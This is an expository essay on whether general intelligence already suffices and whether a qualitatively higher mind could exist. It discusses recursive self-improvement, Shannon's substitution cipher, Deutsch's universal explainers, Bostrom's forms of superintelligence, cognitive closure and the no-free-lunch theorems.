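# Is general intelligence already enough? What universal learning and the no-free-lunch theorems say about self-improvement

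## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

General intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of tasks, including tasks that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. People have considerable general intelligence, since they can play chess and build airliners even though their ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Any system with this ability, living or artificial, is called a *general learner* here. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a higher kind of mind to come after general learners. One common account is that it would arise through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and the improved system makes the next improvement.

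Other writers doubt that a higher kind of intelligence is possible. Their strongest claim is that once a learner is general enough, it can already reach whatever a "higher" mind could find, so every later upgrade only adds speed, memory or data. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall came close to this claim in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He used "universality" for a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and concluded that if human intelligence has reached that level, people could in time understand anything that any other universal learner can. Machines would then differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". He wrote that a large animal eats in gulps and a small one in nibbles, but the small one, given time, could eat all the same food. He was less sure that individuals are universal. He thought the average person might fall just short, and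 he relied most on the example of the scientific community as a whole.

### A cipher and three claims

A simple cipher helps to separate the parts of the claim. Someone writes a message in English and replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, so that every *e* becomes, say, a *q*. The key is the table of replacements. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 (written 26!) possible tables, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon discussed this cipher repeatedly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), one of the founding works of information theory.

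In principle, anyone who is patient and can read English can find the key by trying every table until the text makes sense.

Few can find it in time. Shannon imagined a device that tries one key every microsecond, which would take about six trillion years on average to find the right one. (His own figure is three trillion, because he put 26! at half its true value.) Real codebreakers do far better because each of their trials rules out many keys at once. If every test split the remaining keys into two equally likely halves, about 88 tests would be enough. Such tests are not always available, but counting letters still rules out most keys. Shannon estimated that with 200 letters of ciphertext, the counts sort the alphabet into four frequency groups and leave about 2 × 10¹⁴ keys to try. The same device would then take about three years on average, which is two trillion times faster with no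 change in hardware.

Nobody can find the key without enough ciphertext. Five different letters in a row might stand for *house*, *night* or *bread*, and more thought won't determine which. Shannon calculated that the solution becomes unique at about 27 letters. With 30 there is nearly always just one, and with 20 it is usually easy to find several. With only 15, even an infinitely fast codebreaker could only list every candidate and say how probable each one is. In an artificial language whose letters were all equally likely and independent, no amount of ciphertext would change the probability of any key.

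Shannon kept these matters apart. He wrote of "theoretical secrecy" where the enemy has unlimited time and of "practical secrecy" where labour counts. The strong claim about general intelligence needs the same treatment, because it bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- The reach claim: any problem that some mind could solve with unlimited time, memory and data, an existing general learner could also solve on those terms.
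- The time claim: where a better system succeeds and an existing learner runs out of time or memory, faster hardware and more storage would close the gap, in amounts that somebody could actually supply.
- The evidence claim: no mind can get more out of a body of evidence than it contains, and an existing general learner with enough time to think needs no more evidence than a higher mind would.

Time and evidence can partly substitute for each other. With just over 27 letters of ciphertext, the cipher has a single solution, but finding it takes a great deal of work. Shannon noted that this work falls rapidly as more ciphertext comes in, then levels off. So a learner that seems to lack time may actually lack data, or vice versa, and an experiment that varies only one of them can easily mislead.

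The word "equipment" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include methods. Letter counting is a method, not a faster machine, a bigger memory or a longer ciphertext, yet it accounts for nearly all of the codebreaker's advantage over the device. If methods don't count as equipment, a schoolbook cipher is enough to refute the strong claim as it stands. A defender can fairly reply that a general learner that started with blind trial and error could discover letter counting for itself. But then the question becomes how long the discovery takes, which only the time claim covers.

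### What would count as a higher kind of mind

In this report, a *transcendent capacity* is a mental ability that no amount of extra time, memory or data would give to an existing general learner. Hall calculated that if computers kept improving at their historical rate, ten years after the first human-level AI the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. None of that would be transcendent, since a person with a thousand times as long could do the same. A better search method wouldn't be either, if a slower one would eventually find the same answer. A spy who steals the key to a cipher can outdo every living codebreaker, but that advantage isn't transcendent because the key is data.

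Other cases might pass. Hall asserted that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. If he is right, people have a capacity that chimpanzees can never reach. He also repeated the common opinion that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen in any length of time. That is doubtful, because ordinary students learn relativity from textbooks, and most people may just need more than a lifetime to discover it themselves. The clearest example is a halting oracle, an imaginary device that could tell whether any given program ever stops, which no computer can do in general.

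### Machines, programs and bits

The arguments for and against the three claims rely on a handful of ideas from the theory of computation and prediction.

A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has that computer's description. Suppose one machine can only double numbers and another can only square them. Feed a universal machine a description of the doubler followed by the number 7, and it returns 14. Feed it a description of the squarer and the same 7, and it returns 49. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general rule in a formula which, without the extra data tape they attach to both machines, reads

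U(īp) = Tᵢ(p).

Here Tᵢ is the machine to imitate, p is its input, ī is a code that interprets Tᵢ, and U is the universal machine. An ordinary laptop fits the definition except that its memory is finite. The formula leaves out speed, and an imitation can be far slower than the original. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a passage in which the physicist expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality". The phrase "no amount of extra data" also covers a lot, because data can include programs. A learner that can run any program could, if given the program of a cleverer mind, work through it step by step. If the cleverer mind is itself a computation, the reach claim becomes hard to refute, but only by assuming that somebody already has the program.

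*Inductive bias* means the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns to others before it has seen any data. Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example in which a hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people will guess that the rule leaves every number alone, so that 0 stays 0. But the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations just as well and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, so the observations don't favour any of them. The preference for the plain rule comes from the person guessing. The codebreaker has a bias too, since she expects English. Without some expectation about the message, she could try every table and have no way to recognise the right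 one.

One way to make "plain" precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The Python program `print("7"*10**6)` outputs a million sevens and is 16 characters, or 128 bits, long. For a record of a million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand such records have a program that saves more than ten bits. Similarly, if the cipher's key is a table of swaps drawn at random, it takes about 88 bits to specify, while the rule "move every letter three places along" takes fewer.

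The exact number depends on the programming language, though a universal machine can translate from another language by adding one interpreter of fixed length. It also depends on what the reader already has. Ebtekar and colleagues list several ways to point someone to the text of *Hamlet*, from the full play, to a compressed file, to a download command, to three words for a reader who knows it by heart.

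Bits also serve to score predictions. A predictor gives a probability to each thing that might come next, and its *log loss* is the penalty, in bits, for the probability p that it gave to what actually happened:

loss = log₂(1/p).

Suppose the deciphered message so far ends in *q*, and the next letter is *u*. A predictor that treats all 26 letters as equally likely incurs a loss of 4.7 bits. One that gave *u* a 99% chance loses about 0.0145 bits, and one that ruled *u* out has an infinite loss. The losses add up over a whole text, and a predictor with a small total also yields a short code for the text. This is why bits measure both prediction loss and program length.

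*Regret* is how much more total loss one predictor suffers than another on the same data. Suppose that before every coin toss, Ann gives heads a 50% chance and Bob gives it 99%. After a hundred heads in a row, Ann has lost 100 bits and Bob about 1.5, so Ann's regret against Bob is about 98.5 bits. If half the tosses are tails instead, Ann still loses 100 bits but Bob loses about 333, so Bob's regret against Ann is about 233 bits. To interpret a regret figure, one therefore has to know the rival and the data. High regret is also not always a sign of lower intelligence. Someone who had read the results beforehand would lose nothing, and everyone else would have high regret against him. Ebtekar and colleagues exclude such rivals because nobody could build one. The evidence claim calls for the same caution, because a system may predict better by reasoning better or by having information in advance,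 and only better reasoning would point to a higher kind of mind.

### The same theorems, two conclusions

Both sides of this debate appeal to mathematics, and largely to the same mathematics. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun declared that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying there are "lots of mathematical arguments for this". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied publicly, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorems matter in practice. One version of these theorems shows that no learner beats the others on average over all possible problems, and another shows that every learner fails on some learnable problem. He agreed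 that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but held that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also held that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems.

LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They cite no-free-lunch results against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way.

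Hall described much the same dispute in 2007. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows its range, so it seems that any usable learner must have limited generality. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs and can find any regularity in a string, although no computer can carry it out in full. Marcus Hutter's encyclopaedia article *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) allows for both positions. According to the article, universal learning is possible despite the no-free-lunch theorems, provided the data have some computable structure, and the learner need not know in advance what that structure is.

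Much of the disagreement comes from the resources each side assumes the learner has. Hassabis defends the reach claim. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains could in theory compute anything, people with finite memory, time and attention handle "only a tiny sliver" of the possible problems. These two positions are compatible, because the reach claim sets those limits aside. Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people could learn every computable task even with unlimited resources, but finite memory and attention don't support that denial. A better argument would start from a theorem in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), which states that for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything the first can, and more. The theorem doesn't depend on a shortage of time, and on its face it contradicts the reach claim.

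## The argument from universality

The best-known defence of the reach claim starts from the universal machine, not from theorems about learning. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, put it forward in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation.

Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that human brains may be unable to understand some aspects of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch replied that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, much as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no machinery could supply, he argued, then Rees must be claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers that claim an appeal to the supernatural,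 no better than the myth of Persephone.

Set out step by step, the argument looks like this:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A universal machine can run any program that any other computer can run. | Theorem, proved by Alan Turing in 1936 |
| A universal machine can simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a brain. | Hypothesis about physics |
| A person with enough paper and patience can do the work of a universal machine. | Everyday fact, apart from the unlimited paper |
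| People create explanations. | Observation |
| This ability is universal: if something has an explanation, people can find it. | Conjecture |
| So no mind can understand anything that people, given time and memory, cannot. | True if the conjecture is |

The conclusion follows from the conjecture alone. Whatever another mind understands must have an explanation, and if people can find every explanation, they can find that one too. The theorem and the physical hypothesis only add support, by making it hard to believe that other minds could run on a superior kind of hardware.

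Turing's theorem is about machines, and applying it to brains requires a claim about physics. Deutsch gave that claim its modern form in 1985, when he proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. No experiment has contradicted this, but it could still be false. If nature contained a process that could decide whether any given program halts, a mind that used it could know things that no computer could work out.

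The conjecture has much weaker support. A system is universal only for some class of things. Deutsch's examples include ways of writing numbers. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number, but no finite row of digits gives the square root of two exactly. For a universal machine, the class is precisely defined as everything that some computer can compute. Nobody has an equally precise account of the class of all explanations, so nobody can prove that people cover it. Deutsch doesn't claim a proof. He calls it a guess that an AI would be the same kind of explainer as a person, allows that there might be several levels of universality, and only "tentatively" assumes that there aren't.

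Deutsch's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that everything in the world has an explanation but some explanations are out of our reach. In a review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) summarizes the reasoning as follows: all regularities in nature have explanations, therefore problems are solvable, and if we fail to solve them it is because we haven't acquired the knowledge. Barnum strongly recommends the book but finds its conclusions "often sweeping", and that description fits this conclusion. Quantum theory explains how the sun shines without invoking anything supernatural, but no chimpanzee will ever find that explanation. Deutsch would answer that people can explain things and chimpanzees can't, and that the ability arrives all at once. But that answer restates the conjecture, so the dilemma adds no evidence for it.

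### Running a program and finding one

A universal machine still needs somebody to supply the program. If the instructions of a strong chess program were printed in a book, a patient clerk who doesn't know the rules of chess could follow them line by line and, after some centuries, beat a grandmaster. The philosopher John Searle used a similar clerk, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules and knows no Chinese, to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many people reply that the clerk and the rulebook together do understand, but even if they're right, neither clerk could have written the instructions.

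When there is a mechanical test for a right answer, such as trying a key in a lock, an exhaustive search can find a program or any other solution that nobody has supplied. The search goes through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and applies the test to each. If a right answer exists, it will turn up eventually, so the reach claim is true for problems of this sort.

The proof has little to do with intelligence, since a cheap laptop with unlimited storage can run the same search. If this search is what makes people universal, the laptop is a universal explainer too. Deutsch doesn't think it is, because he distinguishes universal computation from universal explanation. The search is also infeasible. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 125 eight-bit characters, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Better universal methods exist, but their running times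 are still enormous.

Many problems have no mechanical test for a solution, and finding an explanation is usually one of them. Many explanations can fit the same observations, as with the hidden rule on the numbers from 0 to 18, so someone has to choose between them. Deutsch thinks people do this by guessing, criticising the guesses, and keeping those that nobody can alter without spoiling what they explain. That may well be a good description of science, but nobody has turned it into a program, and no theorem shows that it eventually arrives at every true explanation.

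The same gap appears in a shorter version of the argument that Deutsch gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*. Patel asked why AIs will be no more fundamentally intelligent than people, and Deutsch gave a hardware reason and a software reason. On hardware, he said that brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that we can extend both with whatever technology a cleverer being uses. On software, he needed to show that human thinking can arrive at any concept, but he gave another argument about hardware. He imagined that love or mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain, and that somebody is born without it. That part would have exchanged electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so a device that computed the right signals could give the person the missing ability.

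If brains are computers, that is correct. But someone has to know what the device should compute. Engineers could study people who have love or mathematical insight, but if no human has ever had the missing part, they have nobody to copy it from.

### Differences between people

Patel asked Deutsch why, if everyone is a universal explainer, people differ so much in what they manage to understand. By Patel's figures, between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, or could have invented the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, a quantum computing procedure that Deutsch helped devise.

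Deutsch accepted that brain damage is a hardware limit that can leave a person unable to do even what an ape can do. But he was certain that hardware can't be the reason for 24% of a population. The cause must be software, which for him includes what people have learned, the concepts they think with and what they want. He mentioned a man who often says he would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through learning it. Many of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate a couple of generations ago, and they soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak. On his account, adults who can't read a driving licence are in something like a different culture, and they could learn quantum computing, but they would first have to learn a good deal about our culture.

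Patel thought it odd that the same people would also "choose" low test scores and badly paid jobs. He found lower cognitive ability a simpler explanation. Deutsch objected that calling some jobs cognitively demanding assumes the conclusion. In a society where most tasks required Mandarin, someone who never learned it would be stuck with low-level work, and observers might wrongly attribute this to his brain.

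The sharpest exchange was about twins. Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted at birth by different families correlate at about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that no twin study can control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that parents might react, without knowing it, to some aspect of appearance that identical twins share. Patel objected that researchers have never identified this trait, yet parents in separate families would have to respond to it reliably. Deutsch thought this was possible because parents process a huge amount of information about their children and are unaware of most of it. He added that "hardware" doesn't explain the result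 either until somebody says how it works.

That last remark is fair, but the twin result still fits his view poorly. We would expect that result if genes influenced the brain, whereas his alternative needs an unknown trait with a very large effect. He also allows that software can be genetic, as long as people can change it later. Hardly any finding about twins could then count against his view, so none can support it.

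Still, the twin data don't refute the reach claim. An IQ test takes an hour or two, and someone with a low score may need longer to reach the same point. A defender could accept large inherited differences in speed and working memory without abandoning the claim.

Deutsch's examples weaken his argument more. Mandarin, driving and quantum computing are all things that other people already know and can teach. Patel had also asked about inventing the theory, but Deutsch answered only about learning it. Learning from a teacher is much like receiving a program, so at best his examples suggest that almost anyone can run what somebody else has found. J. Storrs Hall's appeal to the scientific community is less vulnerable to this objection, because it only requires somebody in the community to make the discovery.

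Deutsch distinguishes people from animals just as sharply. He guesses that engineers could rewire an ape's brain, neuron by neuron, to hold a human mind, although he thinks it would be highly immoral to try. Patel gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it, which looks like a theory followed by an experiment. Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated inherited program, like the one that steers a wolf between trees it has never seen before. He said animals can't tell a story. Patel suspected that the cat has limited creativity, and that if creativity can be limited, ours might be too.

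The ape is the more informative case because, if its brain has nearly all the hardware that a human mind needs, then universal hardware is common in nature and can't be what sets people apart. The difference must then be in the software, and the theorem about universal machines doesn't establish whether software better than ours is possible.

### Direct and indirect reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, agrees with more of this than one might expect from a writer known for predicting minds far above our own. His third chapter distinguishes three forms that such a mind could take:

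- A speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster, like the sped-up software that Hall described.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present system in many general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet like ours with a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them are alive there at once.
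- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

People who deny that there can be a higher kind of mind accept that minds could be faster or more numerous, but not that they could be qualitatively better than ours. Bostrom uses two comparisons to argue that they could be. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees have had intensive training from human teachers, yet none of them can reason abstractly or plan as we can. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers can, so the difference doesn't all come from living in a large civilisation. Bostrom also cites people with congenital amusia, who can't hum or recognise simple tunes though they are normal in most other ways. They lack specialised circuitry rather than general brainpower. Bostrom suggests that there may be other talents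 that no human has and that would need no more computing power than a human brain.

These cases show that the design of a mind matters when time and memory are fixed, but unlimited time might still make up for a poor design. For example, someone with amusia could compare the printed scores of two melodies note by note to tell whether they are the same.

Bostrom then distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, what it can do as it stands, from its *indirect reach*, what it can do after building something more capable. Each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, and he concludes that "the indirect reaches of these three forms of superintelligence are therefore equal". He says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, if we can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

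Bostrom still expects large practical differences. Any of the three forms could create the others much sooner than we could create the first of them. Direct reach is harder to compare. He doubts that there is any definite ordering, but thinks that quality superintelligence would in a vague sense be the most capable form, because it could solve problems that are "for all practical purposes" beyond the direct reach of the other two. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could have produced its equal. He expects that no number of people could solve some problems without first amplifying their own intelligence. These problems would tend to have many interlocking parts, so nobody could check one step of a solution separately from the rest. Trying every possible answer wouldn't help either, because there is nothing to test the answers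 against.

So Bostrom and Deutsch largely agree about reach in principle and disagree about the time claim. But they mean slightly different things by reach. For Bostrom, a problem is within our indirect reach if we can build something that solves it, even if we never understand the solution. Deutsch's conclusion is about what we can understand, so people who built a machine that understood more than they did would still have to learn the answer from it or merge with it.

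In the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a participant notes that people can work through any program by hand, and asks whether a quality superintelligence would then differ at all from a very fast one. It wouldn't if answers are testable and blind search is allowed. But making up for a missing idea could easily require hardware 10³⁰⁰ times faster, which nobody will ever build.

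Extra people may not be a good substitute for ideas either. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, PhilGoetz said he had counted significant advances in science and technology on four lists. By his count, advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000, so the total hardly depended on the number of scientists. He blamed poor organisation and thought that MegaEarth would suffer from it too. Others in the thread attributed the decline to easy discoveries running out. One of them had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, while each publishable one since had been much harder than the last. The size of the drop is doubtful, because PhilGoetz hadn't published his figures and lists of great discoveries tend to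 favour older ones. But either explanation would make it hard to replace a better mind with a larger number of ordinary ones.

### The "super-equipped" argument

One essayist, writing on an internet forum, goes further than Deutsch and claims to have found a ceiling on intelligence. The essayist argues that researchers who predict superintelligence are really describing "super-equipped intelligence", which is the same kind of thinking with better resources, such as faster hardware, bigger memories and copies that share what they learn. The essayist still warns that an ordinary mind with badly set priorities, working at electronic speed and in charge of a power grid, could do terrible damage without being any cleverer than we are.

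The essay makes a useful distinction up to this point. The ceiling comes from a theory that defines intelligence as the ability to "resolve incoherence under constraint". The essayist says that there are exactly eight ways to do this, and that a mind with all eight perfectly adjusted can't get any better in kind. A system that improves itself would only approach this limit faster.

The essayist builds the eight modes from three types of constraint (on resources, on information and on structure) and four ways of responding (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation). These make twelve combinations, so some rule must reduce them to eight. The essayist doesn't give that rule in the essay and refers readers to a longer paper for the derivation. Even with a rule, the set of eight would be complete only if the lists of three and four were complete, and the essayist doesn't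 argue that they are. The essayist admits that the framework could be wrong, but says that critics ought to describe a ninth mode, and that "I can't conceive it but it might exist" is a poor argument. It is a poor argument for a ninth mode, but our difficulty in conceiving of one isn't evidence against it either, because we would expect to have trouble conceiving of a mode that human minds lacked.

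Even if the list were complete, it wouldn't limit ability, because a small set of basic operations can support very different levels of skill. Engineers can build every digital circuit out of a single type of logic gate. A beginner and a world champion at chess choose differently from the same legal moves. A quality superintelligence wouldn't need a ninth mode if it used the eight in combinations that people would never find.

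The essayist also thinks that a superintelligence's product wouldn't count as intelligent if the superintelligence couldn't, even in principle, explain it to lesser minds. On this view, a proof that no other mathematician can follow is a failure of communication, and any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time.

But following an explanation and finding it are separate abilities. With pencil and paper, anyone can check that

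193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Someone given only the product would need more than ten million divisions to find the smaller factor by trying each prime number in turn. The answer can be fully explained, but that doesn't tell us who could have found it. An output also isn't worthless just because its maker can't explain it. If a chess program keeps winning with moves that no grandmaster can explain, the moves are good. The essayist prefers to call output that nobody can explain "noise", but this is a decision about how to use the word "intelligence" and doesn't affect whether the program wins.

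### Truths beyond human minds

The opposing case is older than Deutsch's book. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that human minds are *cognitively closed* to some truths. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, quote McGinn's definition, under which a type of mind is closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. Failing to answer a question isn't cognitive closure if we only lack the time or money, or if no mind in our position could answer it. For example, we can't observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could an alien in our position. A mind has a transcendent capacity if it is open to some truth that human minds are closed to.

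Fodor argued that some significant truths will be unthinkable for us, a condition he called *epistemic boundedness*. Vlerick (2014) sets out the argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Fodor reasoned that anything that learns must have some built-in structure, since things without structure, such as bricks, don't learn, and that this structure limits the beliefs a mind can form. The first premise is close to the point that every learner needs an inductive bias.

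Chomsky holds that children can learn a language from little evidence because an inborn faculty restricts them to certain kinds of grammar. He extended this account to science, where an inborn "science-forming faculty" would give people access to some theories and shut them out of others. He uses "problems" for questions that we could answer in principle and "mysteries" for those that we couldn't, though he doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between them.

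McGinn was bolder and listed specific problems, including consciousness, the self, meaning and free will. He believes each has a natural explanation that we can't reach. He suggests that people understand things by finding simple elements and the laws that combine them, as they do in physics, grammar and geometry. Consciousness doesn't seem to be built out of parts of the brain in that way.

Vlerick argues that Fodor and Chomsky confuse limits on how we represent the world with limits on what we can represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space, one by using coordinates and the other by zooming in through frames within frames. Each may be unable to think as the other does, but both can pick out any point as precisely as they like. The example shows that structure needn't lead to closure, but it works because the two methods are equally powerful. A creature that could only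 count whole paces would miss most of the points, and we can't tell from the example which sort of creature we are. Vlerick grants that some aspects of the world may be beyond us and denies only that our biology proves it.

Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's method in a 1991 review, which Vlerick and Boudry quote. He wrote that someone who sets outer limits to our powers should at least look at the concepts that recent science has made available. Vlerick and Boudry add that Dennett later recommended "intuition pumps", thought experiments meant to stretch what people can grasp intuitively. They themselves object that McGinn's evidence is mostly bewilderment. He reports that the head spins and that no explanation suggests itself, and concludes that no human could produce the true theory. But we can have a true theory that still feels incomprehensible, and a correct theory of consciousness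 might be like that. Physicists, for example, describe a particle as being in two places at once, and their equations work whether or not anybody can picture it.

This is a good answer to McGinn, but it helps Deutsch less than it seems to. As Barnum notes, Deutsch opposes instrumentalism, the view that some theories are tools for prediction and needn't be literally true. Vlerick and Boudry ask for more than successful predictions, because their scientist must also have a coherent and accurate set of representations. But she doesn't have to grasp it, and a theory that nobody can grasp is a strange example of universal understanding.

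Vlerick also replies that the advocates of closure judge the mind without its tools. McGinn once compared thinking to movement: people walk well, swim with some effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly. Vlerick answers that we do fly, in aeroplanes. Scientists work together and build on the work of earlier generations. They use writing to store what they can't remember, mathematics to work out what they can't picture, and instruments to detect what they can't sense. Kant thought the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently. Vlerick argues that to prove closure, one would have to show that no possible tool could make up for our limits.

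Some of these aids fit easily into the strong claim about general intelligence. Telescopes supply data, writing supplies memory, and collaboration supplies working hours and other people's discoveries. In an example Vlerick borrows, a colour-blind man learns to sort red objects by asking his wife, and he gets the right answers only because she can see red. Mathematics is harder to classify, because it is a method, and people had to invent it with the minds they already had. Vlerick points out that Aristotle couldn't have foreseen the tools that led to relativity, and that we can't foresee future ones. McGinn therefore can't show that no tool will ever help with consciousness, and Deutsch can't show that people will always find the tool they need.

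## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they say about general intelligence

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether human minds can get from the evidence to every true explanation, and neither can prove his answer. The no-free-lunch theorems are proven results about this step, and they apply to any learner that has to predict the rest of the data from the part it has seen, regardless of its speed or memory. Some well-known researchers have concluded from them that general intelligence doesn't exist. If they were right, the strong claim would fail because no general learner would exist.

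### The proof by counting

Suppose a box has three buttons, and each button lights either a red lamp or a green one. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible wirings. Someone presses the first two buttons, and both light the red lamp. Two wirings still fit, one where the third button lights the red lamp and one where it lights the green. If all eight wirings were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so no reasoning from the first two results can predict the third better than chance.

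Every method of guessing therefore does equally well on average. Suppose Carol always guesses that the third button will match the second, and Dan always guesses that it won't. Carol is right about red-red-red, green-red-red, red-green-green and green-green-green. Dan is right about the other four, and a supercomputer would also be right about four, whatever method it used.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. A function assigns one output to each input, as a wiring assigns a colour to each button. With n inputs and k outputs there are kⁿ functions. Once a learner has seen the outputs for m inputs, each of the other n − m could still have any output, so the number of functions that fit the data is

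kⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Now pick one unseen input and fix its output. The other unseen inputs are still free, so the number of fitting functions that give this output is

kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹.

That number is the same for every output. So if all functions are equally likely at the start, any guess about an unseen input has a 1 in k chance of being right, whatever the learner does with the data.

In the earlier example of a hidden rule on the numbers from 0 to 18, which left 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, n and k are both 19 and m is 3. So 19¹⁶ functions fit, and each possible answer for 0 comes from 19¹⁵ of them. More data doesn't help with the remaining inputs. A learner that knew 18 of the 19 outputs would still have 19 functions to choose from, each with a different answer for the last input.

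The usual remedy is to consider only a limited set of rules. One such set contains the rules of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d, where the output is again the remainder after division by 19. Of these 130,321 rules, 19 fit the three observations, but each gives a different answer for 0, so the learner still can't tell which answer is right. Some rule in this set would fit any three observations, so a good fit is no reason for confidence. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. There are only 361 straight-line rules, of the form ax + b, and the only one that fits leaves every number unchanged. If the three outputs had been random, there would have been a one in 19 chance that some straight line fitted them, so this fit looks less like a coincidence.

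But there are many other sets of 361 rules. Ebtekar and colleagues construct one by fixing the first two terms at x³ − 4x² and leaving the last two free. Again, only one rule in the set fits the data, the cubic rule from the earlier example, which turns 0 into 9. A learner that happened to start with this set would have the same grounds for confidence as one that started with straight lines, because the counts are the same. This holds even though Ebtekar and colleagues chose the set after looking at the data, which most people will feel is cheating. A general preference for low powers of x also fails badly on some rules that most people would call simple, such as the one that turns every number from 0 to 9 into 0 and every number from 10 to 18 into 10. Learning theory provides a reason to start with a small set of rules, but no way to identify which small set contains a rule close to the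 truth.

Bayesian and frequentist statistics both face this problem. A Bayesian gives every function a probability and updates these probabilities as data come in. If she starts with equal probabilities, she ends up giving each answer for 0 a probability of 1 in 19. A frequentist might randomly pick a rule that fits some of the data and test it on the rest. The rule will almost certainly fail. If he keeps picking until a rule passes, that rule will still be right about the remaining inputs only by luck.

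David Wolpert published the averaged theorem for learning from examples in 1996, and in 1997 he and William Macready published a counterpart for search. In a search problem, someone looks for the input with the best output but can learn an input's output only by trying it, like a baker testing oven temperatures. If every assignment of results to temperatures is equally likely, a baker who moves towards the temperatures that worked will do no better on average than one who moves away from them. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains how the two settings correspond. In the learning theorem, a learner is scored only on inputs it hasn't seen, and the search theorem covers only searches that never repeat an input. Both restrictions remove credit for memory, which would otherwise obscure the comparison.

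### Learning how to learn

One could reply that experience teaches us which rules to expect. Someone who had worked out a thousand hidden rules, all of them straight lines, would expect the next one to be a straight line too.

The counting argument applies to this reply too. Suppose there are two boxes with three buttons each, which together have 8 × 8 = 64 possible wirings. Once the first box is fully worked out, eight possibilities are left, one for each wiring of the second, so the first box gives no information about the second. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this for any number of problems by giving every function a number. A series of problems then becomes one large function, whose inputs are "first problem", "second problem" and so on, and whose outputs are the numbers of the functions. The original proof applies to this large function unchanged. In the example with 19 inputs there are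 about 2 × 10²⁴ functions. If every series is equally likely, each of these functions has the same chance of coming next, even after a thousand straight lines.

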